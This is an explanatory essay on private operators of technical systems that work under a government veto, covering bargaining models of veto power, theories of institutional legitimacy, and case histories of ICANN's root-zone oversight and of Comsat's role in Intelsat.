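# Private AI Oversight Bodies Under a Government Veto: Control and Legitimacy

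## What a government veto over a private operator is, and how legitimacy is judged

Governments often let a body outside the state run a technical system but keep the legal power to stop what that body does. Such arrangements have covered brokers' conduct, product standards, parts of aircraft certification and the internet's domain names. The outside body, called the operator, makes the day-to-day decisions and carries them out. The state, or the agency acting for it, is the supervising government. A formal veto is the government's legal power to stop an operator's decision before or after it takes effect, whether or not that power is ever used.

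In a hypothetical country, lift manufacturers fund an association that writes the safety code for lifts. Its engineers draft each new edition, its inspectors visit buildings, and its committee fines members who break the code. A ministry must approve every edition before it takes effect. This association is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body that is funded by an industry and writes and enforces that industry's rules, usually under a public agency. A private operator can also be a multistakeholder body, in which companies, technical experts, civil society and often governments share in decisions. The ministry formally has the final say on lift safety, but that leaves open how much of the code it really decides and whether tenants, builders and people across the border have any reason to accept the result.

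### The powers a government can keep

In the example, the ministry must approve an edition before it has legal force, so the edition has no effect while the ministry delays or stays silent. If the ministry could only reverse editions afterwards, each one would bind people at once and stay in force until the ministry struck it down. By the time officials acted, firms would already have bought equipment and refitted buildings to comply. Under either power, the government can only accept or reject an edition.

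A supervising government with amendment power can also change the operator's rules or write its own. This power can matter constitutionally in the United States, where the private nondelegation doctrine bars a private body from exercising government power unless it is subordinate to a public agency.

An appeal challenges a single decision, as when a builder whose lift failed inspection asks the ministry or a tribunal to review the result. Appeals catch errors that someone has the money and motive to contest, but they tend to miss decisions that harm many people slightly.

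A government withdraws recognition by ending the operator's contract, licence or designation, or by giving its task to another body. Public agencies face a similar check. According to Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, ordinary legislation can reverse the choices of an independent central bank or regulator, or revoke its independence, if the agency stays in conflict with what political majorities strongly want. With a private operator, much depends on whether anyone else can do the work, because a ministry with no inspectors cannot easily dismiss the only body that has them.

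### Why governments delegate, and what they risk

Governments usually delegate to private operators for their expertise. As Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden recount in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020), economists following Bengt Holmström have modelled delegation as a trade-off in which a principal gives an agent discretion because the agent has useful knowledge, but limits that discretion because the two want different things. Private operators can also match industry pay for engineers and revise rules without waiting for a legislature.

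They also distance decisions from elections, which democracies sometimes want. Courts, central banks and regulators are independent partly because of the fear that majorities, too, abuse power. Scharpf traces this fear through Montesquieu and the Federalist Papers, and adds that every extra veto position lowers a system's capacity to act. A government that adds approvals to keep control of its operator therefore loses some of the speed it sought by delegating.

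The best-known risk is capture, where a regulator serves the interests of those it regulates. An SRO starts close to that condition, since the industry pays for it. The government can also lose expertise, which happens more slowly and is harder to notice. After fifteen years of approving the association's editions, the ministry may employ nobody who could write one or judge its quality. It also becomes unclear who is responsible when a lift falls, because the association points to the ministry's approval and the ministry points to the association's engineers. *The Elusive Basis of Legitimacy in Global Governance* (2004) describes a similar blurring of responsibility among international institutions, especially where their decisions affect policies outside their original competence. A domestic example would be a lift code that ends up determining which old buildings a wheelchair user can live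 in.

### What a right to refuse is worth

The standard model of this situation comes from American local budgets. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) considers a school board or public bureau that proposes a budget, which residents can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a fallback set by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or zero. The proposer, called the agenda setter, can get a larger budget than the median voter wants, and how much larger depends on the fallback. The same reasoning applies to an operator and its supervising government.

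The possible lift codes can be placed on a line, with higher numbers giving manufacturers more freedom. The current code is at 0. The ministry finds it somewhat too strict and wants 4, while the association wants 10. Each side judges a code by its distance from its own favourite point and knows the other's favourite. The association makes one proposal, and if the ministry refuses it, the code stays at 0, which is 4 units from what the ministry wants. The ministry will therefore accept any code from 0 to 8. The association proposes 8 and the ministry accepts, though it is no better off than under the current code.

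To refuse a proposal, though, officials usually have to read the file, give reasons and perhaps defend them in court. If that burden is equivalent to 1 unit, refusal leaves the ministry 5 units down instead of 4, so it accepts proposals up to 9. Now suppose the current code sits at -6, so outdated that builders cannot lawfully install a modern lift. The ministry is then 10 units from its ideal and would accept anything up to 14 even without the burden of refusing, so the association proposes 10, its own ideal. If the ministry could also amend proposals without any burden, it could rewrite any of them to 4.

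Let *g* be the government's preferred rule, *q* the current rule and *c* the government's cost of refusing a proposal. The highest rule the government accepts is *g* + |*q* − *g*| + *c*. If the operator wants more freedom than either *g* or *q* allows, it proposes that maximum or its own preferred rule, whichever is lower.

| Power the government holds | Current rule | Cost of using the power | Outcome |
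|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Accept or reject | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Accept or reject | -6 | 0 | 10 |
| Accept or reject | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Amend | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Amend (rejecting is free) | 0 | 3 | 7 |

Two rows go beyond the basic case. When the current rule is already at 7, the association proposes nothing, so a ministry that can only refuse has nothing to refuse. The power to amend is worth less to a ministry the more it loses by using it. If the ministry loses 3 units by writing its own text, the association can safely ask for 7. If it loses 4 or more, the power to amend adds nothing to a right to refuse that it can use without loss. Lost knowledge weakens the power to amend, because a ministry without engineers finds any text very hard to draft.

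So a veto weakens as the default gets worse and as review takes more resources, and both can happen without any change in the law. Romer and Rosenthal saw a similar problem in a bill then before Congress, which would have required federal programmes to be reviewed from zero at least every five years. Its supporters hoped to cut waste, but the two economists warned that overloaded committees might grow lax, and that agencies could then exploit the threat of a zero budget for programmes that no majority would let die. The difficulty of reversal can also weaken governments' control over a public body. Scharpf notes that European governments can overturn the Court of Justice's reading of the treaties only if they amend the treaties unanimously and every member state's parliament ratifies the change, and that the court's interpretations went far beyond what the treaty-makers intended.

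The model also makes a record of vetoes hard to interpret, because decades of unbroken approval are consistent with a government that controls everything or very little. In the accept-or-reject cases, the ministry never rejects a proposal because the association proposes only what the ministry will accept. Under costless amendment power, there may be nothing to amend either, since the association gains nothing by proposing anything but 4.

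The 1978 article proposes a test of this theory but does not carry it out. Oregon school districts could levy a sum without a vote, which the state calculated from each district's 1916 base plus 6 percent a year. Districts with a small base in 1916 had a fallback near zero. If the model is right, then other things equal, these districts should have ended up with larger budgets.

Romer and Rosenthal acknowledged that their model left out repeated votes, bargaining across issues, and uncertainty about what voters want. They addressed uncertain turnout and sequences of elections a year later, in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979). Later work shows how much these omissions matter, and that they do not all change the result in the same direction. Kartik and colleagues suppose that the proposer does not know the veto holder's favourite point, so asking for 8 risks a refusal. If the proposer thinks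 that point is more likely to lie near the current rule than near its own ideal, it can do best by offering the whole range between the current rule and its ideal and letting the veto holder choose. The ministry would then choose 4. Under the opposite belief, a proposer that cares only about the average outcome does best to offer only its own ideal. A government that keeps its limits private may therefore recover much of what it loses in the simple model. This secrecy is hard to reconcile with the duty to give public reasons for a refusal, since the operator can learn the limits from those reasons.

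Being able to make repeated proposals can help the proposer. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that an agenda setter who can keep making proposals, each adapted to the result of the last vote, gets her favourite outcome from any starting point, if the range of possible policies is rich enough. The result concerns votes in a legislature, so it is more relevant to a supervising commission that decides by majority than to a single minister.

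The basic model leaves out courts, scandals, any threat to replace the operator, and the people who ride in the lifts. It also assumes that the ministry can tell where a proposal lies on the line, although the reason for delegating may have been that only the association's engineers can.

### A right to rule, and the belief in one

Whether those people should accept the code is a question of legitimacy. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of the term. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, meaning that it is justified in making rules and penalizing those who break them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. An operator can have one kind of legitimacy without the other, since the public may place great trust in an industry-friendly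 operator that nobody monitors, or lose trust in a sound one after a single accident.

Legitimacy also differs from usefulness. A builder may follow the lift code because her insurer insists on it. If the association that writes the code is legitimate, she also has a reason to follow it whether or not she likes the particular rule, much as a club member has reason to follow rules he agreed to. For Scharpf, the function of beliefs about legitimacy is to get people to comply with policies that hurt their own interests, even when they could easily evade them. The need for justification therefore grows with the stakes. On his account, few people questioned the European institutions for decades because their policies did not seem to hurt anything voters cared much about, and the challenge came as the agenda spread to the environment, employment and security. An operator that sets the thread on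 a bolt needs very little justification, but it may need much more under the same veto once it starts deciding who bears a danger.

Scharpf names two sources of such justification. Input legitimacy is acceptance based on who has a say, which requires that people who live under the rules can make the rule-makers respond to them, chiefly through elections. Output legitimacy is acceptance based on whether the rules solve the problem. Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added "throughput" legitimacy, or process legitimacy, which depends on what happens between input and output. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge it by whether decision-makers answer for what they do, and by how transparent, inclusive and open to outside groups their procedures are. For the lift association, input legitimacy would mean that tenants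 can influence the code through a minister they elect, output legitimacy that lifts do not fall, and process legitimacy that the drafting committee publishes its drafts and hears from people who do not make lifts.

Many scholars hold that input and output legitimacy can offset each other, so that good results make up for a weak mandate. Schmidt argues that process does not work this way, because careful procedure will not make people accept bad results or having no voice, while biased or corrupt procedure discredits even good results. Schmidt and Wood largely accept the theoretical criticism that procedure alone cannot establish legitimacy, and they admit that their criteria can conflict. For example, a committee that includes more participants may mostly be adding businesses.

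A government veto adds mainly to input legitimacy, because tenants elect the government and the government can refuse the code. The less credible that refusal is, the less the veto adds. When the association obtains 8, voters who wanted 4 get a code that their own government approved but that suits them no better than the old one did.

### A standard for institutions that govern across borders

Elections are even less useful for judging legitimacy when rules cross borders. Buchanan and Keohane, writing about bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council, began by rejecting three simpler tests. The consent of states is not enough, because many governments are themselves illegitimate and cannot confer legitimacy. The consent of democratic states is a better test, but a weak democracy often has little choice but to join, and so many layers separate voters from the officials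 involved that voters have barely any influence. Global democracy is unworkable because there is no global public, nor any political structure through which one could act.

They propose what they call the Complex Standard in place of these. It keeps the continuing consent of democratic states as a strong presumption, which a few holdouts do not defeat, and adds three substantive tests. The institution must not persist in violating the least disputed human rights. It must deliver benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would do much better. Its conduct must also match its own declared procedures and goals. The UN's Oil-for-Food Program in Iraq is their example of failing the last test. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and the UN's overseers were accused of ignoring its own rules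 on accountability. The tests are matters of degree, so an institution that does well on more of them has a stronger claim, and a shortfall can be excusable if the alternative is bad enough.

Outsiders can seldom check any of this themselves, so the rest of the standard concerns information. The institution must publish usable facts about its work, justify its more consequential decisions, and let outsiders contest the terms on which it is accountable, including to whom. Persistent refusal counts as evidence against it. Openness has drawbacks, since negotiators posture when the public is watching, so Buchanan and Keohane treat it as a very strong presumption that good reasons can rebut. Private operators were not their main concern, but Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, notes that scholars have raised legitimacy concerns about non-state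 and mixed public-private bodies too.

Suppose the neighbouring country uses the same lift code. Citizens of the supervising state can trace the association's authority to a government they elected, which could have said no, but people in the neighbouring country cannot. If those people want a strict code, at 1, the old rule at 0 suited them well. The association's 8 leaves them 7 units away. If the ministry gains full amendment power and imposes 4, they are 3 units away, which is still worse than under the old rule. The stronger veto helps them here, but it would have hurt them if they had wanted 9, and nobody had to consult them in either case.

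This is not a lapse on the ministry's part either. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a democratic government is supposed to answer to its own people, so it tends to disregard foreigners' interests even when it works as intended. They make a similar point about the World Bank, which has long been highly accountable, but to its largest donors. When the United States had authority over the internet's root zone, the master directory of top-level names such as .com, users in every other country were in the same position as the neighbours. Tighter supervision by the US government would not have given those users a say, but their own governments' consent might have. So might an operator open enough for their journalists, researchers and campaign groups to find out what it was doing and press it for reasons.

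## ICANN and the United States' authority over the internet's root zone

A computer must turn a web address into a number before it can connect to the site. It works through the name from right to left, so for an address ending in .uk, it first has to find the servers that keep the records for .uk. It finds them through the root zone file, which lists every top-level domain and the servers responsible for it. A top-level domain missing from this file works for almost no one online. Whoever decides what the file contains can therefore create a top-level domain, give it to a different manager or delete it.

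Until 1998, a small group of American computer scientists managed the internet's domain name system under US government contracts. That year the Commerce Department passed the work to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a new California nonprofit whose international board could not include government officials. Commerce continued to supervise the work, and until 2016 every change to the root zone file needed its approval.

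### One change, step by step

In 2014, a manager of a country's domain who wanted to replace one of its name servers, the machines that answer queries about addresses under that domain, sent a request to ICANN. ICANN performed the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) functions, the central record-keeping for the internet's names and numbers. It reviewed the request, ran technical checks, and then emailed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency in charge, to ask for authorization.

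According to NTIA's 2014 slides on its role, its staff checked that ICANN had sent the email securely, included the standard summary of the change, certified that it had followed its own procedures, and asked for authorization. If ICANN had done all this, they authorized Verisign, the company that maintained the file, to make the edit. Verisign ran its own technical checks, changed the file, and told NTIA and ICANN which edition would first show the new server. ICANN then told the manager. As PIR Center's *Control is Dead, Long Live Control* (2022) describes, Verisign also uploaded each new edition to the 13 authoritative root servers, and the rest of the internet got it from there.

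Creating or transferring a top-level domain required an extra step. ICANN sent NTIA a report and a recommendation, and NTIA checked that the documents were complete before the ordinary procedure began. In November 2014, NTIA received 47 requests to change the root zone file, 30 to change a separate database of contact details, and 22 to create or transfer domains. It answered all of them within 24 hours.

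### The contracts behind the veto

The US government's authority over the root zone rested on contracts. The law professor Michael Froomkin noted in his 2000 article *Wrong Turn in Cyberspace* that Congress had never legislated on the domain name system. The Commerce Department relied instead on its general power to make agreements.

The formal veto came from an agreement with Network Solutions, which ran the root zone file before Verisign bought the company in 2000. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Amendment 11 to Cooperative Agreement Between NSI and U.S. Government* (1998), Network Solutions had to request written direction from a US official before making or rejecting any change. The official had ten working days to answer, and the amendment set no grounds for refusal. The government could also order Network Solutions to hand the file to the new corporation or to anyone else it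 named. The amendment recognized the new corporation only as long as the US government continued to recognize it, and NTIA repeated that condition in the letter that designated ICANN.

ICANN had separate agreements with the Commerce Department. A 1998 memorandum set out the plan to privatize the system. A contract covered the IANA functions from February 2000, and the version that took effect in April 2003 added quarterly reports, according to NTIA. A clause list from ICANN shows that the agency could also inspect the operator's reports before publication. General supervision of ICANN became lighter over time. The 2009 Affirmation of Commitments replaced much of it with periodic reviews, and ICANN could cancel the Affirmation at any time. But the IANA contract and the Verisign agreement stayed in force.

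NTIA made its most public use of the IANA contract in 2012, when it cancelled the tender because no bid met the requirements. It had added new requirements after consultations in 2011. NTIA's *Notice Cancelled Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) Functions Request* lists them, and they included a separation between making policy and carrying it out, a company-wide rule on conflicts of interest, and more respect for national laws. NTIA invited bids in November 2011, and Intellectual Property Watch's *US Government Scuttles Plan To Share Control Of The Internet* (2012) dates the cancellation to 10 March 2012.

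ICANN was among the rejected bidders, but NTIA extended its old contract by six months so that the records would still be kept, as MediaPost's *DOC Cancels Internet Domain RFP* reported. In July ICANN won the new contract with the added conditions, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *US Awards Contract For Key Internet Function To ICANN* (2012). NTIA could not easily have dismissed ICANN, since it had found no acceptable replacement, but it could embarrass ICANN and leave it on a short extension while the terms were still open. That seems to have been enough to secure those terms.

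### The .xxx dispute

In 2004 ICM Registry, a company run by the British entrepreneur Stuart Lawley, applied to ICANN for .xxx, a voluntary domain for pornography. The application round was for "sponsored" domains, each of which had to serve a clearly defined community, and outside evaluators concluded that .xxx did not. The board nevertheless voted 6 to 3 on 1 June 2005 to negotiate a contract. Governments had been slow to object. The chairman of ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), through which states advise the board, had written in April that no member had raised specific reservations.

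Three arbitrators later reviewed the case and found that Commerce officials did not oppose the application at first and apparently favoured it (declaration reproduced as an exhibit in another dispute, ICANN 2016). ICM obtained 88 pages of the department's emails under the Freedom of Information Act. The Internet Governance Project, an academic group critical of US control, examined them in its *Review of Documents Released under the Freedom of Information Act* (2006). In June 2005 a senior adviser, Meredith Attwell, asked colleagues for talking points on why .xxx was a good thing. When conservative groups complained, officials told them that NTIA could approve only the technical side of a domain, and gave them contact details for ICANN's executives. The department also persuaded CNN and the Associated Press to remove references to its role in approving new domains.

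By August the department had received nearly 6,000 letters and emails against .xxx, many with identical text. On 11 August, five days before ICANN's board was due to vote on the contract, Michael Gallagher, the assistant secretary who headed NTIA, asked ICANN's chairman, Vint Cerf, for more time so that people could voice their concerns. His letter contained no threat, but the arbitrators found an indication in the department's documents that such a domain would not enter the root without US approval. A court allowed Commerce to withhold other documents, but their titles also suggest that officials studied how far their authority went. The Internet Governance Project's *Judge says we can't look inside US .xxx deliberations* (2008) lists among them a draft on procedural options for the creation of .xxx.

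The board postponed its decision. The GAC's chairman, Mohamed Sharil Tarmizi, had also written on 12 August to ask for a delay, and according to the Internet Governance Project, both ICANN and the US government cited his letter as the reason. The emails show that NTIA had sent him Gallagher's letter before he wrote his own, although ICANN's list of correspondence (2005) places Gallagher's letter under 15 August, after Tarmizi's. NTIA staff then called GAC members and urged them to send letters opposing the domain. The board voted 9 to 5 against the contract in May 2006 and rejected the application by the same vote in March 2007.

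Causes other than the veto are also plausible. Australia and Sweden, which had no power over the root zone, also wrote against .xxx, and Brazil and Denmark had raised concerns before Gallagher wrote. Directors gave their own reasons, such as the risk that ICANN would have to police content. Cerf, who changed sides, cited growing opposition within the pornography industry. But the timing suggests that the veto may have played a part. Negotiations had gone smoothly until August, and of the objectors, only Washington would still have to approve a signed contract. Susan Crawford, a director who voted for the domain, argued that ICANN should "resist efforts by governments to veto what it does".

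ICM took the matter to ICANN's independent review process and won in February 2010. Tonkin (2010) sent the panel's conclusions to colleagues at ICANN in *Independent Review Panel decision regarding .xxx*. The panel called its findings advisory but refused to defer to the board's judgment. A majority held that the board had found in June 2005 that ICM met the sponsorship test and had not reopened the question fairly. The board accepted specific findings of the panel in June 2010 (ICANN, 2010) and approved the contract in March 2011. The US government publicly criticized the decision but let .xxx into the root zone that April.

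The US government never formally vetoed the domain, but its opposition may have helped delay it for almost six years. In 2005 Washington could influence ICANN's board with a polite letter. By 2011 an independent panel had sided with the applicant, and blocking the domain would have meant overruling ICANN in front of governments that already distrusted Washington's position. In the terms of the lift-code model, refusing had become more damaging, and Washington accepted a result it disliked.

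### A clerk's check or real control

NTIA called its role "clerical and administrative", and its routine work supports that description. Its staff answered within a day and looked mainly for a certificate from ICANN, so they could hardly have second-guessed what they approved. When ICANN and Verisign later built a system without NTIA's approval step, they ran it beside the old one for 90 days to check that both produced identical files.

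Karl Auerbach, an engineer and former ICANN board member, argued the opposite in a comment beneath CircleID's *NTIA Reveals How It Manages the Root Zone* (2014). NTIA had chosen its own steps and could drop them, he wrote, and nothing prevented it from ignoring ICANN and sending Verisign its own instructions. If so, the US government could make changes as well as veto them. Auerbach believed that NTIA had already overridden ICANN over .us, the country domain of the United States, but he gave no details. He also pointed out that Congress or the president could have ordered the agency to act.

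The US government's power over the root zone had a limit outside any contract, because the organizations that run the root servers had no general legal duty to publish Verisign's file unchanged. Auerbach thought they did so from habit and to avoid inconsistencies. Froomkin likewise saw control of the root as publishing data that others, many of them independent of the US government, chose to rely on. If Washington had deleted a hostile country's domain, some operators might have kept the old entry, leaving the internet with two competing directories. That danger was a reason not to use the veto openly.

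The two readings describe different stages of the process. The clerical procedure began only after ICANN had made its decision. NTIA's pressure over .xxx, its most disputed intervention, began more than five years before there was any root-zone request to refuse, so even a complete log of NTIA's authorizations would not show it.

### Froomkin's dilemma

Froomkin argued that the arrangement was illegal whichever reading was correct. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires federal agencies to give notice of new rules and take comments on them, and it lets people challenge the rules in court. ICANN also made rules. It required everyone who registered a name in .com, .org or .net to accept arbitration if a trademark owner complained, and it kept and enforced a requirement that they publish their addresses and telephone numbers.

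Froomkin reasoned that if Commerce reviewed such rules and could overturn them, its approval was a government act and had to follow the procedures that the statute prescribes. If ICANN was independent, Commerce had handed public power to a private body, contrary to the private nondelegation doctrine and the constitutional right to due process. He argued both cases because outsiders could not tell how much influence Commerce had. Either way, the government got regulation that it was unable or unwilling to issue itself, and the people affected lost their usual means of contesting it. Only Commerce could hold ICANN to account, and the department had an interest in calling its privatization a success.

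Froomkin's argument depends on ICANN making policy, since he accepted that merely setting technical standards would raise no statutory or constitutional problem. In *A Response to Professor Froomkin* (2002), Joe Sims, a lawyer for ICANN, and Cynthia Bauerly argued that ICANN was a private body that coordinated the system through contracts and consensus, and that the government had delegated no regulatory power to it. Their description fits the assignment of protocol numbers, but it fits the arbitration rule poorly because anyone who wanted a .com name had to accept that rule.

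The .xxx emails later gave Froomkin's dilemma some support. In June 2005 Attwell wrote that Commerce did not exercise oversight in the traditional regulatory sense and played no role in ICANN's internal governance, in effect calling ICANN independent. Two months later the department intervened in a decision about a single applicant. The courts never settled how much control the government had to keep over ICANN, and the same question about private regulators came before them again in the horseracing cases.

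### Why the arrangement lost acceptance abroad

Froomkin was mainly concerned with American public law. The growing number of users outside the United States could not vote for the government that held the veto. The Commerce Department's own 1998 policy paper had listed their rising share among the reasons for change, and the European Union was already uneasy about depending on a system under American control.

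The .xxx affair intensified this complaint shortly before the World Summit on the Information Society, a United Nations conference where other governments were expected to criticize US influence over the internet. Several of these governments disliked the domain as much as American conservatives did. Sweden's state secretary for communications sent ICANN a letter that asked it to postpone its decision on .xxx and strongly supported making it independent of the United States. In Scharpf's terms, Sweden could approve of the output while objecting to who had the input. The Internet Governance Project concluded that no single government could be expected to keep domestic politics out of its supervision of the internet.

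Pressure grew again after 2012. In a September 2022 review of the changes, Drazek, Carter and colleagues cite a 2012 conference at which UN member states argued over a larger role for governments in internet policy, and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance. They write that the surveillance had nothing to do with ICANN but made people distrust the US role.

In March 2014 NTIA announced that it planned to give up its role and asked ICANN to gather a proposal from the internet's "global multi-stakeholder community". The proposal needed broad support and had to strengthen the multistakeholder model, keep the domain name system secure and stable, meet the needs of those who used the IANA functions, and keep the internet open. In a published Q&A, NTIA (2014) added that it would not accept any plan that replaced it with a government or an intergovernmental organization,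 which ensured that no other state or group of states would inherit its veto.

The announcement surprised many people in ICANN's own community, who generally favoured the change but worried about leaving ICANN with no outside oversight. At a meeting in London that summer, the groups that deal with generic domains such as .com issued their first joint statement, demanding a way to hold the board to account once NTIA gave up its role. These groups had evidently seen the veto as some protection, even though Washington rarely used it.

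### What replaced the veto

A working group spent much of the next two years on new accountability rules and tested them against 38 hypothetical crises, including insolvency and capture by governments. Four American states asked a federal judge in Texas to block the transfer, but the judge refused, and the IANA contract expired on 1 October 2016. Verisign now maintains the root zone file under a contract with ICANN, and no government approves individual changes.

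The Empowered Community is the new check on the board. It is a legal body through which five groups can enforce certain rights under California law. The groups represent regional address registries, managers of country domains, groups concerned with generic domains, individual users, and governments through the GAC. Together they can reject budgets, strategic plans and ordinary bylaw changes, and more basic changes need their approval. They can also remove individual directors or the whole board, inspect records and bring a case for independent review. The bylaws require broader support for more drastic actions. To recall the entire board, four of the five groups must vote in favor and no more than one may object.

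Governments gained a stronger voice but also a new restriction. During the .xxx dispute, the board could depart from the GAC's advice if it gave reasons and tried to find a solution. Under the 2016 bylaws, it needs 60 percent of directors to reject advice that no GAC member formally opposes. But if the board follows such advice and the other groups challenge its decision, the GAC cannot vote on the challenge. Review panels' decisions also now bind ICANN.

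| Power | Before October 2016 | Since October 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a single change to the root zone | NTIA | Nobody outside the companies that process it |
| Reject ICANN's budget | Nobody outside the board | Empowered Community |
| Recall the whole board | Nobody | Empowered Community |
| Review a board decision | Panel with advisory findings | Panel with binding decisions |
| Move the IANA functions to another body | NTIA | ICANN's board, which must reconsider a refusal if the Empowered Community demands it |

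The old veto applied to each entry in the root zone file, while most of the new powers concern ICANN as an organization. If a future board approved a domain that most governments strongly opposed, the Empowered Community could not reject the domain directly. It would have to seek a review or threaten to remove directors.

According to Drazek and colleagues, the community had not been worried enough by September 2022 to use any of its powers. They credit this to careful design and better cooperation between the board and the community. They had all taken part in the transition, and one of them worked for Verisign. The powers may also have gone unused because five groups with different interests find it hard to act together, so their disuse is as difficult to interpret as decades without a veto.

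### The .org sale and the request to cut off Russia

The new system first came under serious strain in November 2019, when the Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports internet standards and access, agreed to sell the registry that runs .org to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Many charities and campaign groups use .org addresses, and they feared higher prices and weaker protection for unpopular speech. ICANN could refuse a change of control under its contract with the registry, and its board did so on 30 April 2020. The board objected to turning the registry from a nonprofit into a company that would have to serve its investors and carry $360 million of debt.

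The board reached this result without any action by the Empowered Community. Two weeks earlier, however, California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, had written to urge ICANN to reject the sale and warned that he would take whatever action was needed. His office supervises charities and nonprofits in the state, including ICANN. Opponents had campaigned for months, so his letter may not have decided the matter. But a public official could still put pressure on ICANN after NTIA had left, and this official answered to voters in a single American state.

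On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke .ru and other Russian domains and to help shut down root servers in Russia. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused on 2 March, saying that ICANN had to stay neutral, that its mission did not include sanctions or punishment, and that its policies did not allow it to disconnect a country's domain unilaterally.

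If NTIA had still held the veto, Fedorov could have taken the same request to Washington, which was then imposing sanctions on Russia. American officials would have had to either refuse an ally in public or confirm other countries' fears about US control of the root zone. The US government did not ask ICANN to act, so the episode tested ICANN's neutrality less than it might seem. ICANN is still an American company, and Congress could try to compel it by law.

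### Who accepts ICANN now

For *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (2021), Hortense Jongen and Jan Aart Scholte looked for evidence of acceptance in 467 survey interviews with people who took part in ICANN's work. The interviews, conducted in 2018 and 2019, combined fixed questions with open discussion. Average confidence in ICANN was fairly high, and it was higher among people at the organization's centre than among those further out. In *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance* (2022), they report that many participants saw large inequalities of influence within ICANN and considered them a problem. These views were mostly not associated with lower confidence in the organization.

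The survey measures legitimacy in the sociological sense, among people who had already decided ICANN was worth their time. The interviewees did not include people who had given up on ICANN or the billions of users who have never heard of it. The survey supports the claim that the multistakeholder model satisfies most of its participants, including some who think others have too much influence.

Some of the sharpest complaints about ICANN's review process come from people who have used it. Sophia Bekele, whose company lost its bid to run .africa, argues in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, published in 2026, that winning a review brings no real remedy. Her company persuaded a panel that ICANN's board had broken its bylaws but still did not get the domain. Dot Registry won its dispute over .inc, .llc and .llp, and ICANN was ordered to pay $235,000 in fees, but the company's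 applications remained denied. A case over .persiangulf ended in January 2026, after eleven years and more than $274,000 in panel fees, when it emerged that the claimant had been dissolved in 2018.

Bekele has an interest in the matter, and her own case and Dot Registry's began before 2016, when panels could only advise. Her example of Namecheap, a company that sells domain names, is more relevant to the current rules. Namecheap challenged ICANN's removal of price caps on .org and .info names in 2019, and a panel agreed that ICANN had not been open enough. Bekele says the contracts did not change. A binding decision that the board acted improperly may therefore leave the disputed outcome in place.

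She also criticizes ICANN on representation, arguing that its procedures allowed governments to defeat an African applicant. She wants the Global South to help write the rules of any future body. Her article responded to Charles Mok, a researcher who has held several posts at ICANN, in a debate over whether ICANN could be a model for governing AI. Mok replied that he did not think it could, and that he did not entirely reject the word "decorative" for civil society's role there. He still defended ICANN, arguing that it had at least included civil society from the beginning.

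## Comsat and Intelsat: a private company running an international system

The US government did not share its power over the root zone with any other government, but in the 1960s it had shared control of a communications satellite network. Other countries co-owned the network, voted on how to run it and shared its income, while an American company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), managed it from day to day. Comsat also cast the American votes on the committee that supervised its management.

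### A private company with public duties

In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Their answer included a moon landing and a global satellite network for telephone calls and television. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025), which considers whether a similar body could build advanced AI, describes the dispute over who should own the network. The Defense Department preferred a private company because it thought public ownership would require slow legislation. The State Department wanted public ownership so that diplomats could negotiate with foreign governments, and the Justice Department feared a monopoly. Officials expected that if they did nothing, AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, would build its own system and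 serve only rich countries.

The U.S. Congress chose a compromise in the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*. Comsat would be a profit-making company outside the government, with 15 directors. Telephone and telegraph carriers would elect six, other shareholders would elect six, and the president would appoint three with the Senate's consent. President Kennedy also nominated the people who set up the company. According to COMSAT's tenth-anniversary history, they served as its board until shareholders could elect one.

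Carriers could buy up to half of Comsat's shares, although satellites would compete with their undersea cables. Ted Westfall said in an interview for the oral-history collection COMSAT History that there was no question the carriers' seats on the board created a conflict of interest.

The government's three directors could not outvote the other twelve, so federal control depended mainly on other powers. Comsat had to tell the State Department whenever it entered business negotiations with a foreign or international body, and the department would advise it on foreign policy. The president could supervise Comsat's relations with foreign governments to keep them consistent with the national interest. If Comsat acted against the purposes of the Act, the attorney general could ask a federal court to stop it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved the network's technical characteristics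 and any new shares or borrowing after the first share issue.

The Act did not make clear whether officials could tell Comsat how to vote abroad, since advice is weaker than an order and "supervision" could mean either. Officials later did give Comsat instructions. GAO, the audit office of Congress, lists the State and Commerce departments and the FCC as the agencies responsible for instructing Comsat when it represented the United States.

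### One company in two roles

In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries agreed on interim arrangements for the network, which became known as Intelsat. The arrangements consisted of two linked agreements, reproduced in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Governments signed the first, and each then either signed the second itself or chose a telecommunications body to sign it. Britain chose its Postmaster General, Japan an international telephone company, and the United States Comsat. The signatories to the second agreement paid for the satellites, owned them jointly, and supervised the work through a committee.

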